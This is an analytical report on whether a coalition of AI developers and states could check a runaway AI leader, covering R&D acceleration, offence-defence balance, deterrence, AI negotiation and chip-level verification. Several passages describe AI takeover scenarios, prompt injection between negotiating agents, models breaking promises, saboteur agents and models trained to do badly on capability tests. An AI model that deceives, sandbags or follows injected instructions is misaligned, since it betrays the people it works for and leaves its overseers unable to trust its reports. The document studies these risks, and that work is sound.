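The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

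The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. It also compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is improving faster than its rivals, which may be speeding up too.

The acceleration is harder to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results from public models could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that results from unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Rivals who watch only released models may therefore think they have more time to respond than they do.

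Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the acceleration would continue if computing capacity stayed fixed. He divides the process into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough.

One can express the strength of the feedback between better AI software and faster AI research as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research in the same time, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the previous one when *r* is 1.2, and about 19% more when *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 16 months when *r* is 1.2 and 29 months when it is 0.8.

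Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck, because they need computing capacity as well as ideas. Suppose a research project takes ten days of thinking and programming, then ten days of running experiments. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times faster would cut the project from 20 days to 11. Even infinitely fast AI could only halve the time, unless it also found ways to run fewer or smaller experiments.

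Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, which is some economists' view that extra research labour makes little difference without extra computing. But a bottleneck could still appear a bit later, and in the example above it would do so at exactly twofold. He adds that some improvements may work only in larger training runs. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, which counts against these worries, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

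AI may also lack judgment about what to research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train models on programming and mathematics by checking their answers automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

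Davidson concludes that the evidence favours continuing acceleration but that it "could go either way". Amadori and colleagues describe a more confident view, which they call the *dominance doctrine*. Its proponents expect AI to take over most AI research and to overcome shortages of computing power by designing better chips, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. A leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its follower if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

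A coalition could run out of time even without such a runaway process. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. Suppose everyone's capability doubles every six months until the leader automates its research and triples its speed, and the others do the same six months later. In those six months, the leader becomes eight times as capable and the others only twice. If the others started with three times the leader's capability combined, they would now have 0.75 times, and the ratio would stay there as both sides grew at the same rate. If automation only doubled the speed, they would still have 1.5 times the leader's capability, but a coalition that could use only 60% of its strength would lose because it would have just 0.9 times.

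### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage by coming to produce nearly all of the world's output, without threatening anyone or breaking any international rule. A coalition waiting for an act of aggression would have nothing to respond to. Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought examines this possibility. He starts by noting that economies have mostly grown exponentially, and two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do most work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, so its growth rate may rise as its economy gets larger.

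He models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with outputs of 60 and 40 and initial growth rates of 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years the larger has an output of 600 and the smaller has 100, raising the larger country's share from 60% to 86%. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output for the larger country, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.

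Trade weakens the argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country, or a group of allies, would need more than half. Forethought thinks the leading AI country might get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (It has about 1 unit of output for every 3 elsewhere, and a ratio of 8 to 3 would be 73%.)

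No country makes everything it needs, however, and the United States would have to recreate much of the chip industry if it stopped trading. Davidson doubts that this dependence would protect other countries. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could regain the lost output quickly if its economy doubled every year.

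Davidson takes copying more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. Washington would have to block many profitable sales to keep the technology at home. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of one country might also try.

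The commenter who expected fewer leaks thinks even a small country could succeed with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Even on this more alarming view, the others might stop the leader if they acted together early enough.

Potential allies also have a reason to refuse to help. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this should be wary of joining the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding promises might hold the group together, and that a single country has a government to prevent a split.

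All these arguments depend on unusually fast growth. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an earlier report by Davidson, describes growth of 30% a year by 2100 as plausible but far from certain. Research might keep getting harder, or a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back the rest of the economy. Most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

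### Acting early and waiting

Holders who expect to become weaker have a reason to act while they can still win. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why bargaining may fail to prevent a fight that both sides know would be wasteful.

Suppose a coalition and a leader divide 100 units a year for two years. A fight destroys a fifth of the units still to be divided, and the winner takes the rest. The coalition has an 80% chance of winning this year but only 20% next year. If it fights now, it can expect 128 units (80% of 160). If it waits, it can get at most 116. Even if it gets all 100 units this year, the leader will have no reason next year to concede more than the 16 the coalition could then expect from fighting (20% of 80). So the coalition fights now. Both sides would do better if the leader gave up 65 units each year, but the coalition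 couldn't trust the leader to do so in the second year.

If the coalition's chance of winning fell only to 40%, the leader could offer it up to 132 units over the two years and avoid a fight. In Powell's theory, the danger of a fight therefore comes from rapid shifts in power. A leader that grows more slowly can offer the others enough to accept each step until they can no longer resist.

Acting early could mean an embargo, a court case or sabotage of the leader's AI project. Forethought suggests that middle powers facing American dominance should first demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. A pause or slowdown would give them more time if it held back the leader more than everyone else, but the United States might refuse.

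Waiting is more tempting when nobody knows what the leader wants. In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996), Powell analysed a problem like Britain's in the 1930s, when it was losing ground to Germany but was unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went. Resisting at once risked an unnecessary war, but conceding risked a later war from a weaker position. A declining state may reasonably make some concessions first, to avoid fighting an opponent that would have been satisfied with them.

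The twelve holders would lose 120 in total by resisting and 1,200 if the leader dominated them. Suppose resisting now would work 90% of the time. In six months they will know whether the leader wants to dominate them, but resistance will then work only 60% of the time. They should act now if they think the chance that the leader wants to dominate them is above 25%, and wait if it is lower. If the leader is growing so fast that later resistance would work only 30% of the time, the threshold for acting now falls to about 14%.

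The holders may not agree on these chances. If six think there is a 15% chance that the leader seeks dominance and the other six think there is a 35% chance, only six will want to act in the slower case, when nine are needed. The holders may also not know how fast the leader is growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that other developers could not use it to speed up their own work. A company can have a good commercial reason to hide the figures that others need to judge how long they have to respond.

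## Offence, defence and whether coordination is needed at all

A holder that can protect itself cheaply doesn't need to know how fast the leader is growing or whether anyone will help. Suppose each of the twelve holders could make itself safe by spending 10, and would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. Each would pay for its own protection whatever the others did, and the leader could not weaken the rest by bribing a few. But if protection cost each holder 150, none would buy it. If protection were that expensive and attacks were cheap, the leader might ruin the members of even a large coalition before they could help each other.

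### Two tests of the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, split the offence-defence balance into two questions. Must a state spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack? And with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to wait?

Whether a small holder can defend itself alone depends on how much attack each unit of defence can offset. A holder with 5 units of capacity facing a leader with 40 needs each unit of defence to offset eight units of attack. If twelve such holders pool their 60 units, each unit has to offset only two-thirds of a unit of attack.

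The second question affects when a coalition must form. Jervis argued that when striking first gives an advantage, wars are quick, so states must recruit allies in advance and react to ambiguous signs of danger. When defence is strong, they can wait for clearer evidence. AI holders would therefore have the least time to build a coalition when they most needed one.

Strong defence also protects the leader, which is a drawback for the other holders. Jervis noted that a state that is safe because it is more powerful than others can exploit them from that position of safety. A leader with secure data centres could keep growing, or cut off customers whose models run on its computers, with little fear of retaliation by force. Defending their own servers would not protect those customers from being cut off.

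### Closing the gaps

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

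In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces at a few points. The main example has ten points. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there, and no more than one unit can usefully fight at any point.

| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
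|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Doubling both armies from one unit to two helps the attacker, but further growth eventually helps the defender. A defender with five units has half a unit at every point, and no attacker can break through, even with fifty units. This is the best case for a small AI holder, because once it has invested enough, its safety no longer depends on the leader's strength.

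They found the same pattern in software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, both at random, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

zero-days. In a program with 100 flaws, an attacker has 9 zero-days if both sides find 10 flaws, 25 if both find 50, 9 again if both find 90, and none if the defenders find them all. Better AI tools could therefore help attackers first and defenders later.

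An attacker may need only one flaw, however, so defenders who find 90% of them may be in serious danger. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. The similarity between AI models makes their votes less reliable, but it could help defenders because similar models may find the same flaws.

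### The case for relying on defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralised politics does best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of conflict and eventually "rule by the strongest".

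In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, AI that has escaped human control kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. He added that the defences don't have to be perfect, since a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

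He sets three conditions for such defences to work. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up even somewhat.

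Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thought that defenders six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the frontier, but the same lag would mean a much larger capability gap during the rapid progress Kokotajlo expects.

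Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that the defensive technologies in the scenario would come from AI, which could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. He was writing about AI that disobeys its users, but a holder that designs its defences with a model rented from the leader runs a similar risk even if the model obeys the leader perfectly.

### Copying the leader's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a more general reason to think that others could keep up. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with different values from ours could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain the group about as much influence. Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in arguments, not as an established fact.

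If AI holders can copy one another's strategies, a group with 60% of the world's computing capacity could do anything that a leader with 40% could do. If those strategies also work equally well on a small scale, even a holder with 5% could keep its share without allies. For example, if the leader grows by reinvesting its profits in chips, every other holder could do the same and grow at the same rate.

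The second step fails when size brings extra advantages. A holder with 5% of the capacity may not be able to train a frontier model, so it would have to join others to copy the leader. The twelve would then face the problems of free-riding and side payments again, which the assumption leaves out by treating a group as one actor.

It also fails if the leader's first attack is decisive, since holders whose systems have been destroyed can't copy it. And holders may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to imitate it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai saw a tension between AI that respects its users' short-term wishes and AI that competes well in the long run. An obedient AI may let its holder make mistakes that a more ruthless competitor would avoid.

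Threats of mutual ruin cause a different problem. Suppose a war has a 40% chance of ruining both sides, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The holders value winning at 100, living under the leader at 50 and ruin at 0. Fighting is then worth 45 to them, so they would rather submit. If the leader values both submission and ruin at 0, it would rather fight than submit. The holders could make the same threat, but the leader would know that they didn't want to carry it out.

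### When everyone can attack

Giving powerful AI to many holders also gives them new ways to attack. If 1,000 holders each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack, there is a 63% chance of at least one attack in any given year. Other people's AI can help punish the attacker, but it can't undo the damage.

Buterin warns that in a world where attack is easy, someone may present themselves as a protector and permanently take control. An AI leader could gain power this way without attacking anyone, because after two or three disasters caused by others, the public might ask it to disarm everyone else. Buterin thinks that people who want to spread AI widely but pay too little attention to defence have no answer to this.

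If attack were easy, potential allies would also fear each other more. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. The twelve holders would have to guard against one another as well as the leader, much as Qin's rivals did.

Welfare may not fall steadily as attack gains an advantage over defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attack has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and their wars are large when they do fight. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be quicker and use fewer resources. This would not reassure AI holders who care about their independence, since an aspiring dominant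 actor wants a quick victory that takes few resources.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, questioned how much new technology alters the balance, citing in part the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths don't measure the balance. The objection seems right, because few people may die either when defence is strong or when attack is so easy that the victims surrender.

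### What Mythos showed about software

Attackers have to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a clearer improvement in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

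It is less clear how much Mythos improved the search for flaws. When Project Glasswing began, the number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched much harder.

The developers of curl, a widely used code library, had already checked it with several AI tools when Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result for software whose defenders have already found almost all the flaws, although one library can't show how common such software is.

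If older models can find most flaws, AI holders who lag behind can do much of the defensive work themselves. But Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch flaws much sooner to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

The model's ability to defeat good defences is also uncertain. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. According to Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit, the institute's researchers found that Mythos could attack vulnerable networks without human help but could not determine whether it could do meaningful damage to well-defended ones.

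Mathematical proof offers stronger protection than searching for flaws. A programmer states a property, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program has it. No attacker can then find a counterexample, however intelligent its AI is. Such proofs have historically taken a great deal of work, and verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. A proof also covers only the stated property, and it doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an employee or tampering with a chip.

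Buterin expects software security to strongly favour defence in the end, because developers will use AI to find bugs, or to write proofs of this kind, before they release their code. His main evidence in 2025 was a trend in bug rates from a survey that an AI tool compiled, which is weak support for such a strong prediction.

### Disease, persuasion and physical force

Defending against disease takes much longer than patching software, because people have to make and install physical things. Buterin estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These figures are his guesses about what is possible, and they assume very many people adopt the protections.

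A contagious biological weapon is probably more useful to someone who wants to destroy than to someone who wants to rule. An aspiring dominant actor would have to protect its own people first, and a mass vaccination might alert everyone else. Such weapons endanger the coalition more indirectly, because fear of them could persuade people to accept a protector.

Persuasion is hard to classify as offence or defence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. AI can therefore correct false beliefs, but a propagandist could also use its ability to change people's minds.

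Buterin wants each person to have an AI on their own device that checks what they read and is loyal only to them. It does not have to be as capable as the persuader's AI, since the person is thinking too. He would start with politicians, officials and programmers, because getting everyone to use one would take too long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that such defences would appear in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

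In physical conflict, much depends on how well an attacker can concentrate its forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to follow their pattern, but defence against drone swarms may. If so, cheap drones could help attackers when they first spread and help defenders later, as their numbers grow.

The offence-defence balance can be hard to judge even after a war. Jervis recalled that the first analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Later studies cast doubt on this. AI holders are therefore unlikely to agree beforehand on whether they can safely wait.

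### Deterrence by a single state

Nuclear weapons let one state deter a stronger one without a coalition. No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but an attacker can expect the victim to destroy it in return. Jervis argued that this has much the same effect as an advantage for defence, provided that each side's weapons can survive a first strike. Neither side then gains by striking first, and security is relatively cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

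If a leader would gain 500 from controlling the others and lose 50,000 from nuclear retaliation, a 1% chance of retaliation cancels the gain. France or Britain could therefore remain hard to conquer even with much weaker AI than the leader's.

But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they might not use them to protect anyone else. A nuclear threat is also believable only when a state's survival is at stake. An actor that gained control through contracts, elections or faster economic growth might never take a single step that seemed to justify nuclear war. A sufficiently advanced AI might also help that actor find an opponent's submarines or disrupt its command systems, which would remove the threat of retaliation.

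In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could work earlier. They argued that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, attack its data centres. They called this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed between the major powers.

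The proposal needs only one capable state that is willing to act. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of noticing the bid in time and a 70% chance of stopping it if it does, which gives a 42% chance of success overall. If three such rivals acted independently, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice they would see much of the same evidence and might all miss the same bid. Each would also prefer that another state take the risk of retaliation, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

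Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to tell when a rival is close to superintelligence, so they could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In contrast, a nuclear attack is unmistakable once it has happened. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

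Sabotage may only delay a project whose owner has other data centres and copies of its work. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Sabotage can also help the leader, because if a weaker state can disrupt the leader's training runs, the leader can probably disrupt a joint laboratory its rivals are building.

### Patching as a shared good

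Even defences that take few resources often require some cooperation. Suppose all twelve holders use a program with 100 flaws. Each holder finds 20 flaws at random, and the leader finds 80. If a holder fixes only the flaws it has found, the leader can use about 64 against it. If the twelve share their discoveries, they fix about 93 flaws, and the leader can use only five or six. The benefit of sharing would be smaller if their AI systems tended to find the same flaws.

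When holders share the flaws they discover, each is tempted to free-ride, because a holder that finds nothing gets the same fixes as everyone else. A state may also keep a flaw secret so that it can use it against others. In some networks, security depends on the weakest member, since an attacker who breaks into one supplier can reach its customers.

Installing the fixes has shared benefits too. Suppose installing a patch costs a firm 10 in staff time and disruption. The patch reduces the firm's expected losses by 6, and reduces expected losses by 20 for others whom attackers could reach through the firm's computers. The firm won't install it, although doing so would reduce total expected losses by 26.

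Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Cooperation on cyber defence should be easier than an embargo or a boycott, because firms already have reasons to secure their software against criminals and nobody has to name the leader as an enemy.

A developer at the frontier may pay for much of the defence, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a *differential access* programme, in which the developer lets only selected defenders use the model. An aspiring dominant actor could give such access only to defenders that stay out of a coalition against it.

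Governments can also make neglecting defence more expensive. Buterin suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. In the patching example, a firm that expected to pay even a quarter of the losses it caused others would install the patch, because it would then save 11 by spending 10.

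## AI-assisted negotiation, verification and conditional commitment

AI holders that can't protect themselves individually have to agree on terms, check that everyone keeps to them, and make it hard for anyone to back out. AI could help with all three.

### Finding terms that everyone accepts

Suppose the twelve holders must settle ten issues, such as who compensates the chip supplier and what triggers an embargo, and each issue has four options. That makes about a million packages. If each holder would accept 40% of them, and the holders' preferences are unrelated, only about 18 packages would suit all twelve. A conference that tried packages at random would go through about 60,000 before finding one that suited everyone. An AI mediator could ask each holder privately what it would accept, score every package, and publish only those that suit all twelve.

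The holders would be tempted to exaggerate their demands. If each claimed to accept only 30% of packages, the mediator would probably find no package that all twelve accepted.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does a simpler version of this search. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as ranked ballots and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

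In the original experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The AI gave minority opinions about their fair weight at first, but too much weight after it processed participants' criticisms. This bias might help a coalition that would fail if its least willing member left.

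But a statement about the voting age binds nobody, and the participants lost nothing by agreeing to one. People also still have to read and reply to drafts, which *Habermolt* (2026) identifies as the remaining bottleneck. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

### How AI agents have bargained

AI agents can already make simple deals in large numbers. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as rents and job offers. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents instructed to be warm reached deals more often but got less from them, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. Some agents also benefited from *prompt injection*, which means slipping instructions into a message so that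 the other side's AI follows them. A holder whose agent followed such instructions could give away its position without noticing.

A stronger model can also exploit a weaker one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus got $65 for a broken bicycle that Haiku sold for $38. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

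The twelve holders have similar models, so they should be able to bargain with each other on fairly equal terms. They would be at a disadvantage if each negotiated separately with the leader, whose agent is about six months ahead.

Specialised software may bargain better than a general language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggled over prices. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none. The models were small enough to run on one workstation, so the result may not hold for frontier systems. Training only in one-to-one negotiations may also leave a program poorly prepared for competition. One program trained this way found a partner 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when shippers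 were scarce and it had to compete for them.

Coalition talks have more parties, and one of them may secretly be working for the leader. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with five AI agents that negotiated over five issues. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly tried to prevent one. The same agents played 20 games and rated each other's trustworthiness after each game.

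By the fifth game the honest agents usually knew who the saboteur was. Even so, between 47% and 64.5% of games ended without a deal when the agents had these ratings but no advice on using them. Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur. But some honest agents expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the proposal would fail, so they voted no too. This is much like the problem of joining thresholds.

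Advice on how to use the ratings greatly helped agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast, whose agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 68.5% in one setting, but it made little difference to those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games without ratings, though their saboteur was also a DeepSeek model and may have been less effective.

Reaching a deal is also easier than keeping one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in simple games, including the volunteer's dilemma, and then let the models choose their actions privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of cases, though they hadn't chosen them and faced no penalty for breaking them. An agent might keep its word more often if its holder told it to, but the other members would have no way of knowing what its instructions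 were.

### What members need to check

The coalition needs to know how much computing power the leader has, what it is training, and whether the coalition's own members are keeping to any sanctions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why computing power is the easiest AI input to monitor. Frontier training requires a great deal of it, the large data centres that house it are hard to hide, and suppliers can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

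| What members need to know | Possible evidence | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power the leader has | Factory records and a register of chips and data centres | Chips sold before the register began |
| What the leader is training | Signed records from the chips | Training on chips that can't produce such records |
| Whether members are keeping to an embargo | Customs data and chips that can prove roughly where they are | Software, parts or advice |
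| Whether a member has taken a side payment | Company accounts, intelligence and whistleblowers | Promises of future favours |

A developer won't let its rivals read its code to prove that it is obeying a limit. As a solution, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, which would monitor all data going in and out of the AI chip. It could use a secret key to sign statements about what the chip had done. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Outsiders could check the claim without learning the exact amount or anything about how the model works.

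If someone opened the case, the device would erase its key and could destroy the AI chip. The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block a large training run that lacked a current licence, or stop the chip if its owner hadn't installed an update for three months.

Enforcement matters because verification alone restrains only an actor that others can punish. A leader that no longer feared punishment could stop providing evidence. A chip that enforced a rule would keep blocking violations even after someone had smuggled it to a secret data centre.

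The leader and the coalition would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and that the device would work only when the outputs of both matched. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was in the sample. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training runs, which need many devices, than at preventing the theft of a powerful model. A thief might need just one compromised device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

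### What existed in 2025 and what was only a proposal

When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, some AI chips could already encrypt their work and prove a few facts about how their owners had set them up. These features did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which frontier training requires, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support it. Open-source security chip designs and commercial tamper-resistant cases also existed.

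The complete device was only a proposal. Nobody had shown that a case could protect an AI chip against a determined state, and no international body existed to oversee production. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to be less secure and to support only simple rules.

Even with perfect hardware, a limit on computing power wouldn't stop a developer from finding better algorithms, which Anthropic's Kaplan considers the main source of recent progress. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with more chips could use them to find such algorithms faster. Limits on a model's measured capabilities would address this more directly, but developers might train models to do badly on the tests.

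### A mutual veto over computing power

Aarne and Petrie's simplest proposal for keeping a balance between blocs is to let each disable much of the other's AI computing. Chips would need a licence that expired regularly, and each bloc could refuse to renew the other's. They don't expect this veto to be used often, but it is meant to let states that are falling behind demand that the leading state slow down or share its technology. They compare it to mutual assured AI malfunction, but without physical attacks.

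In the example of the twelve, suppose every AI chip on both sides needs a monthly licence from the other side. When the leader demands a veto over AI law, the coalition stops renewing the leader's licences. The leader then stops renewing the coalition's, and within a month neither side can run its AI chips. Both would rather negotiate than let this happen.

The threat is weaker if some chips don't need a licence. Suppose a quarter of the leader's 40 units and a tenth of the coalition's 60 are on older chips without the licensing hardware. After a mutual shutdown, the leader would have 10 units and the coalition 6. The coalition would need a reliable count of the leader's older chips before accepting a mutual veto.

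Suppliers could at first require renewable licences only for new chips. If the leader grew from 40 to 60 units in a year by buying chips that needed the coalition's licence, the coalition could return it to 40 by refusing to renew the licences. The coalition's own 60 units would keep working because they would run on older chips. But the leader would know about this risk when it bought the new chips, so it would probably accept them only if it had no other supplier.

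### Contracts that take effect together

A holder that joins a boycott early may lose 10 and achieve nothing. An *assurance contract* removes this risk because it binds its signers only if enough others sign too. If the contract required nine signatures, none of the twelve holders would have to act until the coalition was large enough to outweigh the leader.

Signing would then be safe, but a holder that expects the contract to fail would still gain nothing by signing, so everyone may wait. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a *dominant assurance contract*, in which an organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if the contract fails.

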